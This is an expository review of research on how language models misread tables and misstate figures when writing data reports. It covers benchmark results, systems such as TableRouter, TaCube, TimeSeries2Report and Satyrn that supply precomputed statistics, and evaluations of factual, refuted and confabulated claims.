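Financial reports show how errors vary with the reasoning required. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *FAITH*, took sentences from the annual reports of 453 large US companies, removed one figure from each and asked models to restore it from the report's tables. Each report had 19 tables on average. They sorted the figures by what a model had to do to recover them:

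| Task | Figures | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy one cell | 1,606 | 97.0% | 91.8% | 91.1% | 47.8% |
| Compare one measure across periods or categories | 635 | 82.6% | 94.0% | 90.4% | 49.9% |
| Combine two measures, as in a profit margin | 135 | 94.1% | 96.3% | 77.8% | 43.7% |
| Combine three or more measures | 10 | 80.0% | 90.0% | 30.0% | 10.0% |

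The last row covers ten figures, so one answer changes a score by ten points. The sorting into categories is also weak, because Zhang and colleagues took each figure's category from the models that had recovered it. The drop was steeper in a smaller set of 300 figures that financial experts had sorted by hand, where Llama 3.1 8B copied 35.3% of single cells correctly but got only 6.9% of comparisons right. The test may also inflate the scores of the three strong models in the table, because the researchers kept a figure only if all three had judged that the tables contained enough information to recover it.

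A common mistake was to find the right number but drop its scale, as in "$150" for "$150 million". Correcting this error would have raised Llama 3.3 70B's score from 37.0% to 57.7%. A data fact includes the unit, which helps prevent this mistake.

Other mistakes came from choosing the wrong calculation. In one sentence, a fund had bought 90% of a venture that owned a $62.1 million shopping center, and the models had to fill in the price of the fund's share. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 correctly calculated 90% of $62.1 million as $55.9 million, but they ignored the mortgage. Gemini 2.5 Pro worked out from a table that the mortgage was about $39.7 million, subtracted it from $62.1 million and took 90% of the remainder, which gave the correct answer of $20.2 million. Code would have helped only if the person writing it had known to subtract the mortgage.

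Models make more errors with means than with maximums and minimums. Zhou, Yashwante and colleagues (2025), in *CaTS-Bench*, asked models to describe time series, such as monthly sales or daily case counts, and checked the statistics in the descriptions, allowing a 5% error. GPT-4o's maximums were right 99.8% of the time and its means 92.1%. For QwenVL, a small open model, the figures were 78.8% and 49.6%. A model can copy the maximum from the series, but it has to calculate the mean from every value. When QwenVL wrote a program to do the calculations, 98.5% of its means were right. The score covers only the statistics a description includes, so a model can also avoid errors by leaving out the mean.

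Zhou and colleagues also tested whether models could match values to dates. They gave each model a series of numbers and the date of the first one, and asked which of several options was the value for a later date. On long series, most models did little better than guessing. On series of only six values, GPT-5.1 chose correctly 46.7% of the time. The researchers had removed questions that another model answered correctly, so the remaining ones were unusually hard. The results still suggest printing the date beside every value so that the model does not have to count positions.

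Errors also arise when a model misinterprets what a table covers. In *FreshTab*, Onderková, Plátek and colleagues (2025) had models write single-sentence findings from recent Wikipedia tables that fit easily in the context window, and paid people to mark the errors. One model wrote that the film *Bird* had won the most awards at a festival, but the table listed only *Bird*'s awards. The models made fewer errors on these tables than on an older set, partly because they wrote simpler sentences, so a lower error rate can mean a less informative report.

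### How far the results carry over to the strongest models

Many of the worst scores so far come from small models, and they are a poor guide to how leading models perform. On the same figures in FAITH, Qwen3-8B scored 30.6% and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 95.6%. Yang and colleagues tested nine models with, by their count, 1.7 to 20 billion parameters, so their rates do not show how often a leading model misreads a table.

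Tests from 2026 with leading models still found errors, mainly in calculations over many rows. Ravnik, Ličen and colleagues (2026), in *FinSheet-Bench*, built 24 spreadsheets with the layouts of real private equity files and invented contents. They pasted each one into the prompt as text and asked one question at a time, without letting the models run code. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 82.4% of the questions right. The top three models together scored:

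| Question | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Look up a value | 93.6% |
| Find a total, average or extreme | 76.2% |
| Count companies | 66.7% |
| Find the median of a ratio | 33.3% |

The scoring was lenient, since numerical answers within 5% counted as correct. A total of $1,620 thousand for the shop would pass, although the correct total is $1,687 thousand. Counting was probably hard because a model has to work out from plain text where one fund's companies end and the next fund's begin. The spreadsheets marked these divisions with bold type, borders and colors, which disappear when software converts the sheet to text.

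File size still mattered, but less consistently than in the tests of small models. On the largest file, with 152 companies, the ten model set-ups averaged 48.6%. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 each scored 55% there with extended reasoning, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 82%, about the same as on the other files. Layout could also matter more than size. The set-ups averaged 56.8% on a file with 34 companies but 70.7% on one with 114.

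*Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) also found that layout affects accuracy. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 78% to 86% of questions correctly when an Excel file marked a block of cells as a formal table, but 48% to 58% when the block looked like a table but wasn't marked as one. All three also did better on workbooks with four to eight sheets than on smaller ones.

Ravnik and colleagues found that writing out more reasoning raised GPT-5.2's score from 57.7% to 80.4%. But a model that goes through a long input item by item can run out of reasoning tokens before it finishes, which *Oolong* (2025) reports even in strong models. A model can also judge every item correctly and then combine the results wrongly. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) separates these errors from those caused by misjudging an item, and finds that combining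 remains difficult for models.

### Tables that do not fit

Some tables are too long to fit in a model's context window. GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose window holds 16,000 tokens, could not process 6 of the 24 files in FinSheet-Bench. Larger windows raise the limit but don't remove it. The file with 152 companies takes about 44,000 tokens, or 290 per company, so a window of a million tokens would hold roughly 3,500 such companies. *TableRoute* (2026) describes a collection of tables that average 5.7 million tokens, the longest with more than a million rows.

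Software that sends such a table to a model has to leave most of it out. The simplest way is truncation, which keeps the beginning and drops the rest. In the experiments of *Table-r1* (2025), one model received only the first ten rows and another received tables cut off at 4,096 tokens. The paper counts "missing table information" as a separate type of error, for cases where the answer was in the removed part. If truncation dropped the shop's fourth quarter, a model could read and add the remaining rows correctly and still report annual sales of $1,256 thousand. That figure would be $431 thousand too low, but nothing in the remaining rows would show it.

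Sampling, which keeps a random selection of rows, at least allows an estimate. If a table has N rows and the software keeps n of them, the estimated total is N times the sample mean, with a standard error of

N × (s / √n) × √(1 − n/N)

where s is the standard deviation of the values in the sample. Suppose a shop has 100,000 orders and the software picks 1,000 at random, with a mean of $50 and a standard deviation of $40. The estimated total is $5 million and the standard error is about $126,000, so the true total could easily be $250,000 higher or lower. No improvement in the model's reading or arithmetic can narrow that range, because the information is not in the prompt. Extremes are worse, since the largest order has only a 1% chance of being in the sample.

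A database query can handle a table too large for the prompt, because it can go through the rows one at a time and keep only a running total or the largest value so far. Queries also help with tables that would fit. In an example from *Same Content, Different Representations* (2025), a query found the youngest of hundreds of users, while models that read the table as text returned arbitrary ones. The result takes only a few tokens, so software can send it along with the rows that do fit, as Bolourani and colleagues do in TableRouter.

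## TableRouter: the same rows with and without computed statistics

Computed statistics clearly help when a table is too long for the prompt. Bolourani and colleagues used TableRouter to test whether the statistics also help when the prompt already contains every row the model needs. They distinguish evidence access (the prompt contains the information that determines the answer) from evidence use (the model gets the answer from that information).

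TableRouter answers questions and does not write reports. Its results still matter for reports, because writing a derived figure takes the same work as answering a question about it. To write "sales for the year came to $1,687 thousand" from the raw table, a model has to work out the total, just as it would if the manager had asked for it. The test doesn't require the model to decide what is worth mentioning, and the wording around the answer doesn't affect the score.

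### Two routes and a rule

Bolourani and colleagues explain the system with an example table of 48,213 car listings. Someone asks for the average price of Toyotas made after 2015, and 1,284 listings match. Even at ten tokens each, those listings would take 12,840 tokens, but TableRouter allows only 2,000 for selected rows, so the model would see only a sample.

TableRouter therefore filters the full table by make and year and gives the model a count of 1,284, a mean of 24,890, a minimum of 6,500 and a maximum of 71,200, followed by the listings with the lowest and highest prices. In this computation route, the model only has to pick out the mean and copy it. The line of statistics falls a little short of a full data fact because it doesn't include the currency.

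The same statistics do not help someone who wants the price of listing 31907, because that question needs the original row. For such questions, TableRouter has a coverage route, which sends selected rows and column summaries. To select rows, the software compares each row's meaning with the question's, looks for shared words, and keeps an index from each value to the rows that contain it, so it can find listing 31907 by its number. The summaries describe whole columns, so for the Toyota question they would give the mean price of all 48,213 cars.

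Fixed rules choose the route, without a language model. A question takes the computation route if it meets three conditions:

- The table has more than 60 rows or takes up more than 600 tokens.
- The question suggests a calculation or comparison, with words such as "average", "how many" or "at least", or asks whether some condition holds.
- At least one statistic that the software has computed matches the wording of the question, for example because both name the same column.

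All other questions take the coverage route, where the model receives the whole table if it fits in 2,000 tokens. The model would receive the shop's four quarterly figures and have to add them itself.

The software also uses word matching to select what to compute. It looks for up to four conditions in the question, such as the make and the year, picks the columns to calculate with, and produces up to 18 lines of statistics. It then cuts these to 600 tokens and calls the model once.

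### Forty-five questions with the rows held fixed

Bolourani and colleagues tested evidence use with BIRD, a public collection of questions about databases, each with a query that returns the correct answer. They used these queries to find the rows that determine each answer, and selected 45 questions whose rows fit in 2,000 tokens. Each model answered every question twice, once with only the rows in the prompt and once with the same rows plus their count, sum, mean, minimum and maximum. The answer was a count for 41 questions and a sum for the other four.

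| Model | Rows only | Rows and statistics | Gain in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.0% | 80.0% | 40.0 (26.7 to 55.6) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.8% | 71.1% | 33.3 (17.8 to 48.9) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.7% | 93.3% | 6.7 (0.0 to 15.6) |

The intervals come from redrawing the 45 questions at random 1,000 times, so they show how much each gain depends on which questions are in the test. They are wide because the test is small. Qwen2.5-7B went from 18 to 36 correct answers, Llama from 17 to 32, and Qwen3.5-9B from 39 to 42.

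Given only the rows, Qwen2.5-7B got 27 questions wrong, although most of them only required counting rows that a query had already filtered. The rows contained all the information it needed, so better retrieval could not have fixed these errors.

Bolourani and colleagues warn that the added statistic may itself be the answer. In that case the experiment compares counting with copying and does not show that statistics improve a model's reasoning. The objection matters less for report writing, where the model is meant to copy the figure. But even with the statistics in the prompt, Qwen2.5-7B missed 9 of the 45 questions and Llama missed 13. The models may have picked the wrong statistic from the five or relied on their own count.

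The gain for Qwen3.5-9B was only three questions, and its interval reaches zero, but larger models still benefit from computed statistics when the records are long. *Mergeable Model-Side Aggregation States for Long-Context Language Models* (Song, Yin et al., 2026) tested Qwen 3.6 with 35 billion parameters and Gemma 4 with 31 billion on long lists of labelled records. The computed figure in these tasks is a step towards the answer. For example, a model has to choose between immediate action and continued monitoring, depending on whether more than 100 different users have reported an error.

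In 94 of these tasks, the records fitted within the 150,000-token limit. Working from the records, Qwen got at most 57.4% right across prompt styles, and Gemma at most 79.8%. When the software supplied the computed figure, Qwen got 96.8% and Gemma 100%, even though the figures were slightly inexact because the software estimated the number of distinct users with a compact method that has a typical error of about 2%.

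Song and colleagues then replaced the computed figures with false ones that changed the correct choice. Qwen chose the option that the false figure implied in 92.8% of tasks, and Gemma did so in all of them. If the code that computes a data fact has a mistake, the model will usually repeat the mistake. When the researchers let both models write and run Python programs on 1,200 of the tasks, both got every task right, compared with 91.1% for Qwen and 99.3% for Gemma with the estimated figures. Qwen's programs and reasoning took about 1,260 tokens per task, while an answer from a supplied figure took about two.

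### When a statistic is the wrong evidence

Statistics take up space that rows could have used, and they cannot answer every question. Bolourani and colleagues measured the cost by comparing TableRouter with two simpler policies. One always sends selected rows and column summaries. The other, which they call Computation-First, sends statistics whenever it finds a reasonable excuse to. These are the scores with Qwen2.5-7B:

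| Policy | 1,200 lookups | 304 database questions from BIRD | 311 questions on nine long tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rows and column summaries | 79.8% | 24.7% | 32.5% |
| Computation-First | 64.0% | 35.5% | 40.8% |
| TableRouter | 75.9% | 34.5% | 42.4% |

On lookups, Computation-First scored almost 16 points lower than the policy that always sends rows. The lookups were multiple-choice with four options, so random guessing would score 25%. On the other two sets, which contain many questions about totals and counts, statistics raised accuracy by 8 to 11 points.

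TableRouter also lost about four points on lookups, because its rule sent 244 of the 1,200 questions to computation. On those 244, Computation-First answered 46 fewer correctly than the rows policy, which is about the size of the loss. A question's wording doesn't reliably show whether it needs computation. For example, "What was the total for the fourth quarter?" contains the word "total", but the shop's table already has the answer in one cell.

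A prompt can include both the computed statistics and the rows. Bolourani and colleagues put the statistics first and filled the rest of a 2,000-token prompt with rows. Across all three models, this raised accuracy on the two database sets by 6.2 to 14.1 points over rows and summaries alone. On lookups, it raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by 1.3 points over the same baseline.

The statistics also have to fit the question, because a general summary of the data is a poor substitute for the particular figure that someone needs. TAP4LLM, an earlier system, picks a sample of rows and can add notes on each column. Bolourani and colleagues gave it the mean, minimum, maximum and other statistics of every whole column, within the same 2,000 tokens. With Qwen2.5-7B, TAP4LLM's score stayed at 16.4% on the BIRD questions, rose from 27.0% to 35.4% on the long tables and fell from 54.3% to 47.5% on lookups.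 For a report, the software therefore has to know what the report is about before it computes anything.

Some calculations also went better with rows. Bolourani and colleagues put together 1,660 questions of mixed types on the tables from the lookup test. TableRouter got 47.1% of the counts right, against 25.4% for rows and column summaries, but it did 20.4 points worse on means and 25.4 points worse on differences. Overall it scored 4.9 points lower, with an interval from 2.2 to 7.7. Bolourani and colleagues trace some of the errors to statistics computed over the wrong rows. In other cases the model answered wrongly even with the right numbers in the prompt. A model without the rows can't detect the first kind of error, because a mean over the wrong rows looks as precise as the right one.

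*TabScope* (Wang, Gan and Qi, 2026) also chooses what to show the model for each question, but it computes nothing from the table. It classifies the question and then supplies either a narrowed table or the full one. Narrowing helps most when the answer depends on a small part of the table, while questions that compare or combine many rows may need all of it. Averaged over GPT-5-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, choosing for each question scored 82.2% on Wikipedia tables, against 80.3% for always sending the full table. On tables averaging 734 rows, the scores were 68.1% and 67.3%. These gains are much smaller than TableRouter's improvement of about ten points over rows and summaries on the database questions. The models and tests differ, but the comparison suggests that doing the calculation matters more than choosing which rows to show.

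### New databases, and why most answers were still wrong

On all three benchmarks and with all three models, TableRouter beat six other ways of fitting a long table into a prompt, by 1.2 to 18.3 points. But Bolourani and colleagues had seen results on two of those benchmarks while designing TableRouter's rules, which could have biased the comparison. They froze the rules on October 5, 2026, and then ran a new test with 299 questions on 55 tables from 27 databases they had not used before. The tables had 10,000 to 186,697 rows.

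| Method, with Qwen2.5-7B | Correct | Average prompt in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Table cut off at the limit | 9.0% | 23,479 |
| LLMLingua-2, which compresses the text | 16.4% | 1,517 |
| Rows and column summaries | 20.1% | 1,931 |
| Computation-First | 35.5% | 654 |
| TableRouter | 35.8% | 969 |

TableRouter beat LLMLingua-2, the best of the six outside methods, by 19.4 points, with an interval from 13.7 to 25.8. Computation-First did almost as well as TableRouter, so the routing rule added nothing measurable on these questions. That is unsurprising, since the questions came from database queries and TableRouter sent 206 of the 299 to the computation route.

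TableRouter still got almost two thirds of the answers wrong, and the fixed-row experiment helps to explain why. Qwen2.5-7B answered 80% of the questions correctly in that experiment, where the correct query had already picked the rows. In ordinary use, the software has to work out from the question's wording which rows and which calculation it needs. The 45 questions in the fixed-row experiment were different and simpler, so the gap can't be attributed to this step alone, but other results also suggest that the step causes errors.

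Many BIRD questions come with hints, which every method in the main comparison can use. Without them, TableRouter's score on the 304 BIRD questions fell from 34.5% to 29.3%, and the share of questions it sent to the computation route fell from 65.8% to 55.9%. The check that compares statistics with the question's wording also rejects useful ones, and removing it raised accuracy on the nine long tables by 2.3 points. Bolourani and colleagues acknowledge that their rules can miss a paraphrase or misread a condition.

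The token limit, the scoring and the model also affect the results. On 48 of the 200 BIRD questions that took the computation route, some of the matching statistics did not fit in 600 tokens. A list with one item missing gets no credit. Qwen2.5-7B is a small model from 2024. With the same system, Qwen3.5-9B scored 41.8% on the 304 BIRD questions.

Computing is another consideration for anyone who wants a single report from a table. TableRouter uses far less of it per question than a prompt with the truncated table, but only if many questions share one index. The largest index took 834.5 seconds to build. Bolourani and colleagues estimate that it takes 10 to 14 questions for the computing saved over truncation to make up for building the largest BIRD index. Much of the work of building an index is for finding relevant rows, and a report that needs only totals and averages could get them from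 ordinary database queries.

### TaCube and the problem of choosing a calculation

*TaCube* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2022) gave models computed results before TableRouter did. It added them next to the table for BART and TAPEX, two small language models that predate ChatGPT and that the researchers trained for the task. TaCube is named after the data cube, a store of totals that database software computes in advance so that analysts do not have to wait for them.

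Computing everything in advance is impractical for all but the smallest tables. The shop's four quarters can form 15 groups to add up, but a column of 40 rows can form more than a trillion. TaCube therefore looks for words in the question that suggest an operation, matches other words to row and column headings, and tries only the combinations that fit. A second program ranks the results, and the model receives the top ten, or the top five for Wikipedia tables.

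These are BART's scores on the calculation questions in TAT-QA, a set of questions about financial reports:

| Calculation | Table only | With computed results |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.8% | 40.4% |
| Average | 2.8% | 55.3% |
| Difference | 4.3% | 40.9% |
| Division | 5.6% | 27.8% |
| Percentage change | 0.0% | 78.7% |
| All calculations | 2.6% | 47.5% |

BART could hardly calculate, so almost every correct answer must have come from the computed results. The gains are therefore a poor guide to what a current model would gain, but the remaining errors are informative. TaCube's rules produced the correct result for only about 70% of the calculation questions, which left the model nothing correct to copy in the rest. Other errors occurred when the ranking dropped the correct result or the model chose a different one. On Wikipedia tables, where few questions need arithmetic beyond counting,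 TaCube raised TAPEX's accuracy only from 57.5% to 59.6%.

TaCube keeps the whole table in the prompt, while TableRouter replaces a long table with a short extract and needs no training. Both depend on software that guesses the right calculation from the words of a question.

### Battery readings as rule-based descriptions

When a report's subject is fixed, its designers can avoid much of this guessing by deciding in advance what to compute. *TimeSeries2Report prompting enables adaptive large language model management of lithium-ion batteries* (Yang, Guay and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind for large batteries that store electricity for the grid. It turns readings of voltage, current, temperature and charge into a written report on how the battery behaved.

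TimeSeries2Report cuts each series into slices of ten readings and fits a straight line, y = at + b, to each slice. The software labels a slice "increasing" if the slope a is above a threshold ε, "decreasing" if it is below −ε, and "stable" otherwise. Other rules find turning points, outliers and unusual fluctuation. The software then merges neighbouring slices with the same label and uses a template to write a sentence, such as one stating that a cell's voltage kept increasing from the 1st reading to the 50th. A language model arranges these sentences, which already include the direction of each change, into a report.

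Yang and colleagues compared this with giving the models the raw readings. In one example, the average voltage of 16 cells rose from 3.3629 to 3.4046 volts over an hour, fell to 3.3412 within the next ten minutes and then stayed near 3.3387. From the raw readings, Qwen3-14B reported a rise to 3.4 volts followed by a stable period at 3.39, missing the fall. It also gave the typical spread of voltage between cells as 0.0024 volts, three times the true 0.0008. With the rule-based sentences, the same model got the fall and both figures right.

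A larger Qwen model scored the reports by comparing each statement with a report by human experts, giving one point for a match, half a point for a near match and none for a mismatch. On laboratory data, the sentences raised the scores of four models by 6% to 57%. They also helped on data from a working storage system, except on aspects such as whether a signal fluctuated, where the models already did almost perfectly with raw readings.

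This comparison favours the rules because the experts used the same thresholds as the software to decide where a trend began and ended. A model that divided the same curve at slightly different points could lose marks for a reasonable description. The error in the voltage spread is stronger evidence, because it is a plain average with no threshold.

Yang and colleagues also ran a test that does not depend on the experts' wording. They gave the models 90 minutes of readings, asked them to predict the battery's average charge ten minutes later, and compared the predictions with the recorded values. Qwen3-14B's typical error (the root mean square) was 20% lower with the generated report than with the raw numbers.

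## Satyrn: reports written from computed statements

TimeSeries2Report's rules describe only batteries. Sterbentz and colleagues, at Northwestern University, wanted to write one set of rules for each kind of report and reuse it on any database, whether about wildfires, rents or court cases. They call their approach analytics augmented generation, after retrieval augmented generation, a common method that finds relevant documents and adds them to a model's prompt. Existing documents might not contain a state's rank among the fifty or the change in a county's poverty rate, so Satyrn computes such facts from the database, writes each one as a sentence and adds it to the prompt.

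### From 2.3 million fires to nine sentences

One of Satyrn's published examples is a report on Oregon, based on records of 2.3 million US wildfires from 1992 to 2020. The user fills in a short structured request with the type of report (a ranking), the subject (Oregon), the measure (median fire size) and any filters, rather than asking a question in ordinary language.

Before anyone can make such a request, someone has to describe the database in a file called a ring. The wildfire ring lists two kinds of object, states and wildfires, and links their properties to columns in the database. It gives the column `fire_size` a readable name ("fire size") and a unit (acres), and labels the values as numbers suitable for arithmetic and ranking. Each fire's ID is also a number, but the ring labels it as an identifier, so Satyrn will not average the IDs. The other labels are for categories, dates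 and free text. The ring also records that each fire belongs to one state, so Satyrn can infer that a median fire size per state makes sense even though the database has no such column.

The instructions for each calculation form a plan, which Sterbentz and colleagues write in their own small language, SQR (pronounced "seeker"). In ordinary words, the plan for Oregon's rank is:

1. Get the name of every state and the size of every fire.
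2. Group the fires by state and find the median of each group.
3. Sort the states from the largest median to the smallest.
4. Number the sorted rows.
5. Return Oregon's number.

The sorting and numbering come from a template with blanks for the subject and the measure, so the same template can rank judges by their number of cases. Satyrn translates the completed plan into SQL, the standard language for database queries, and uses the ring to connect the tables.

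The order of the steps matters. *Analysis Augmented Report Generation*, an earlier draft of the Satyrn paper by Sterbentz, Barrie and colleagues, includes a diagram of a similar plan for Idaho that filters out the other states before numbering the rows. As drawn, it would rank Idaho first out of one. The Oregon results are in the right order, so the error is probably only in the diagram, but the same error in an actual plan would put a false statement in every report that used it.

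Each plan template has a matching sentence template. The one for ranks is "{EntityReference:0} is ranked {Result:0} according to {Metric:0}." The request and the ring supply the names, the query supplies the result, and the finished sentence is "Oregon is ranked 4 according to median fire size." The blueprint for a ranking report produces nine such sentences, with these contents for Oregon:

| Fact | Result for Oregon |
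|---|---|
| Median fire size | 280 acres |
| Number of states | 50 |
| Rank | 4th |
| Top three | Alaska (969 acres), Nevada (427), Idaho (316.7) |
| Gap to the highest state | 689 acres |
| Average of the state medians | 158.82 acres |
| Smallest state median | 62 acres |
| Largest state median | 969 acres |
| Is Oregon above the average? | Yes |

Satyrn then builds a prompt from these sentences, a description of the report and style instructions. The published prompts include the instruction "Use only the facts provided in the context."

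The Oregon sentences are not quite complete data facts, because none of them gives the time period. They may also leave out a filter. The fires in the database burned 180 million acres, an average of about 78 acres per fire. A few huge fires usually pull an average far above the median, so state medians of 62 to 969 acres are surprisingly high. Satyrn may have excluded small fires, as it does in the Idaho example, which counts only fires larger than 30 acres. If so, a model given only these sentences cannot tell the reader about the filter.

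### What GPT-4 added

GPT-4 copied every figure in the Oregon report correctly, but it called 158.82 acres the "national average". That number is the average of fifty state medians, so a state with few fires counts as much as a state with many. The draft's version of the report ranks Oregon fourth by "average" fire size, although the fact concerns the median. The final version also ends with advice to continue fire prevention, which nothing in the prompt supports.

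A report on rents in Los Angeles has a more serious mistake. GPT-4 placed the city's highest monthly average rent "in the middle range of rental costs", but it ranked 15th out of 538 regions, in the top 3%. The same report gives the highest rent of any region as $28,465.28, in Glenwood Springs, Colorado. That is almost six times the second-highest rent, $4,789.68 in Key West, so it is probably an error in the data. Satyrn computed the maximum correctly from the data it had, and GPT-4 called the result "staggering" without questioning it.

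### Two hundred reports, checked claim by claim

Sterbentz and colleagues tested Satyrn on 200 reports from eight domains: healthcare, the environment, housing, criminal justice, education, the courts, incomes and business. Each report ranked a subject among its peers, compared it at two dates or compared it with a benchmark. According to the draft, the reports contain 3,319 claims.

Two of the researchers read each report and classified its claims as factual, refuted or confabulated. Factual claims appeared in Satyrn's statements or followed clearly from them, refuted claims contradicted them, and confabulated claims had no basis in them. The researchers counted each list item as a separate claim and ignored titles and linking phrases. Their agreement on the share of factual claims was high, at 0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

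The evaluation compared Satyrn with GPT-4 given only a description of the report, and with GPT-4 using Code Interpreter, which had the data files and had to write its own analysis. It also included a version of Satyrn that gave the model query results as tables instead of sentences. Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B are smaller open models from the French company Mistral.

| Input | Model | Factual | Refuted | Confabulated |
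|---|---|---|---|---|
| No data | GPT-4 | 47.7% | 10.8% | 41.6% |
| Data files and Code Interpreter | GPT-4 | 57.0% | 33.7% | 9.3% |
| Satyrn's results as tables | Mistral-7B | 54.8% | 31.4% | 13.8% |
| Satyrn's results as tables | Mixtral-8x7B | 62.8% | 19.4% | 17.8% |
| Satyrn's results as tables | GPT-4 | 83.2% | 3.2% | 13.6% |
| Satyrn's results as sentences | Mistral-7B | 89.1% | 3.8% | 7.1% |
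| Satyrn's results as sentences | Mixtral-8x7B | 86.3% | 3.4% | 10.3% |
| Satyrn's results as sentences | GPT-4 | 86.3% | 1.1% | 12.6% |

These figures are from the final paper. The draft gave 47% for GPT-4 without data and 58% for Code Interpreter, and put Satyrn about 30 points above Code Interpreter.

GPT-4 was right almost half the time even with no data, because it made few specific claims. Many of its sentences contained placeholders such as "X%" instead of figures, which left little for anyone to check. Others were true but uninformative, such as a statement that a value lay between the minimum and the maximum. A high share of true claims therefore doesn't make a report useful if it leaves out the findings.

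Sterbentz and colleagues also used an automatic tool, UniEval, to score the reports for fluency and coherence. Reports that GPT-4 wrote without data scored 0.971 for coherence, while Satyrn's reports with Mixtral scored 0.929, so the coherence score does not show whether a report is useful.

The refuted column matters most for anyone worried about wrong numbers. About a third of the claims in Code Interpreter's reports contradicted Satyrn's facts, compared with 1.1% to 3.8% for reports written from sentences. Most of Satyrn's remaining errors were unsupported additions, which count as confabulated. This category includes opinions, advice and definitions that were not in the prompt, even when the definitions were correct. GPT-4 added more of these than Mistral did, which is how it could have a lower factual score while contradicting the data less often.

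Raters were also instructed to ignore subjective qualifiers, so "greatly increased" passed if the value had increased at all. Fan and colleagues would count some of these sentences as overstatements.

### Sentences or result tables

Mistral-7B lost 34 points, or 36 in the draft, when tables replaced the sentences. Mixtral lost 23.5 points and GPT-4 only 3.1. The calculations were the same in both versions, so the difference came from how the models read the results.

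But the tables were messy, with unclear headings. For a report on poverty in Lake County, Illinois, the prompt contained a series of small tables with column names from the query, such as `alias_0//County//name`. Two tables had identical headings but different values, 8.74 and 6.58. The sentence version labeled these as the percentages of residents in poverty in 2010 and 2020, and specified that the comparison covered counties with more than 100,000 people.

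GPT-4 worked out the years, probably from the order of the tables and the request to compare 2010 with 2020. Mistral got Lake County's figures right but mislabeled those for the comparison group. It described 10.23%, the 2020 average for all the counties, as the average "across all the years in question". It then reported the 16.69% fall between 2010 and 2020 as a fall from this supposed all-years average to the 2020 average.

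The experiment therefore changed both the form of the results and the amount of information in them. Tables with years, units and plain headings might have closed much of the gap, but Sterbentz and colleagues did not test any. Their result supports giving a model labelled results, but is weaker evidence that the labels have to be in sentences.

Sentences did not prevent every mistake. Given the full set for Lake County, Mistral wrote that the county's 2010 poverty rate was above average, although the prompt gave the rate as 8.74% and the average as 12.28%. It also wrongly placed the county closer to the maximum of 18.03% than to the minimum of 4.63%. The blueprint for this type of report compares the changes over time but not the starting values, so Mistral made these comparisons itself. A blueprint could prevent such errors by including any comparison a writer is likely to want.

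Mistral and GPT-4 also described the other counties as "in the United States", a detail not in the prompt. GPT-4 also attributed the fall in poverty to the county's efforts, though the data show only that the rate fell.

### How fair the comparison was

The raters used Satyrn's own statements as the answer key. When a report from GPT-4 alone or from Code Interpreter disagreed with those statements, the researchers checked the data by hand. This protects the competing methods from some errors in the key. But if a Satyrn query was wrong and the model repeated its result, the claim would still count as factual, so the score for Satyrn's reports mainly measures how accurately the model repeats the statements it receives.

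The key could also favour one reading of an ambiguous request. In an example about a school district's dropout rate, the prompt asked Code Interpreter how far the district was from the top of the ranking "according to the metric". Code Interpreter answered 207 places, whereas Satyrn's blueprint would give the gap between the district's dropout rate and the top-ranked district's. The draft reports that most claims in this example were wrong, so ambiguity may explain some of the difference but not all of it.

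Satyrn also had an easier task, because its developers had written the analysis plans for the three types of report, while Code Interpreter had to work out an analysis from a description each time. The comparison is fair for an organisation that produces the same report every month and has the resources to write the plans. Satyrn can't help with a new question that no plan covers until someone writes one.

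Code Interpreter could not run in three of the eight domains (wildfire, court and business) because of limits on the size and number of files, so its average covers a different set of reports from Satyrn's. It also often failed to produce a report, and the researchers reran it until it did. Its score does not count those failures, which makes Code Interpreter look more dependable than it was.

All the models date from 2023 and 2024, so the scores are out of date. Newer models probably write much better programs, judging by the Python results of Song and colleagues, so a 30-point lead over Code Interpreter in 2024 is weak evidence of the lead over a current system. Satyrn's main practical advantage at the time was that it worked with small models. Mistral and a compressed version of Mixtral each ran on a single graphics card, so an organisation could produce reports without sending its data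 to an outside company.

### Repairing the table before the model reads it

Researchers at the University of Aberdeen found separate evidence that the form of the input matters. *Improving Factual Accuracy of Neural Table-to-Text Output by Addressing Input Problems* (Sundararajan, Sripada and Reiter, 2024) used only the politics tables in ToTTo, a collection of Wikipedia tables in which people have highlighted some cells for a model to describe. The paper's examples require copying and labelling rather than arithmetic, so they show what can go wrong without any calculation.

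The researchers began by marking the factual errors by hand in texts from two sizes of T5, an older Google model they had trained on ToTTo. They traced the errors to problems in the tables, often cells that contained several things at once. In a table on the 2014 Senate elections, one cell held the names, parties and vote shares of all the Alaska candidates. Dan Sullivan had beaten Mark Begich by 48.0% to 45.8%, but T5 reported 45.8% to 3.7%. The error disappeared when the researchers gave each candidate a separate row, with the party and vote share in separate columns.

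In other cases, the highlighted cells left out essential information. For a referendum in Minnesota, the input had the percentages without the labels "No" and "Yes", and T5 reported that 53.84% of voters had approved a measure they had rejected. Adding the labels corrected the error. In a table on the 1996 House election, the input omitted the winner's 90% share. Meta's Llama 2 13B gave the winner the loser's share, 7.54%, and invented a figure of 22.38% for the loser.

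Other repairs replaced unclear headings, such as a bare "±" for the change in seats, and shortened tables of more than 100 rows. This is how the number of factual errors changed:

| Model | Texts | Errors before | Errors after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-base | 124 | 134 | 51 | 62% |
| T5-large | 86 | 95 | 41 | 57% |
| Llama 2 7B | 40 | 50 | 24 | 52% |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 45 | 11 | 76% |

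Errors in numbers fell from 7 to 1 for the smaller Llama model and from 6 to 1 for the larger. The repairs did much less to stop the models from adding information of their own. The smaller model made 5 such errors both before and after the repairs, and the larger made 7 before and 5 after. Satyrn's results show the same pattern, with few contradictions of the data but a steady share of unsupported additions.

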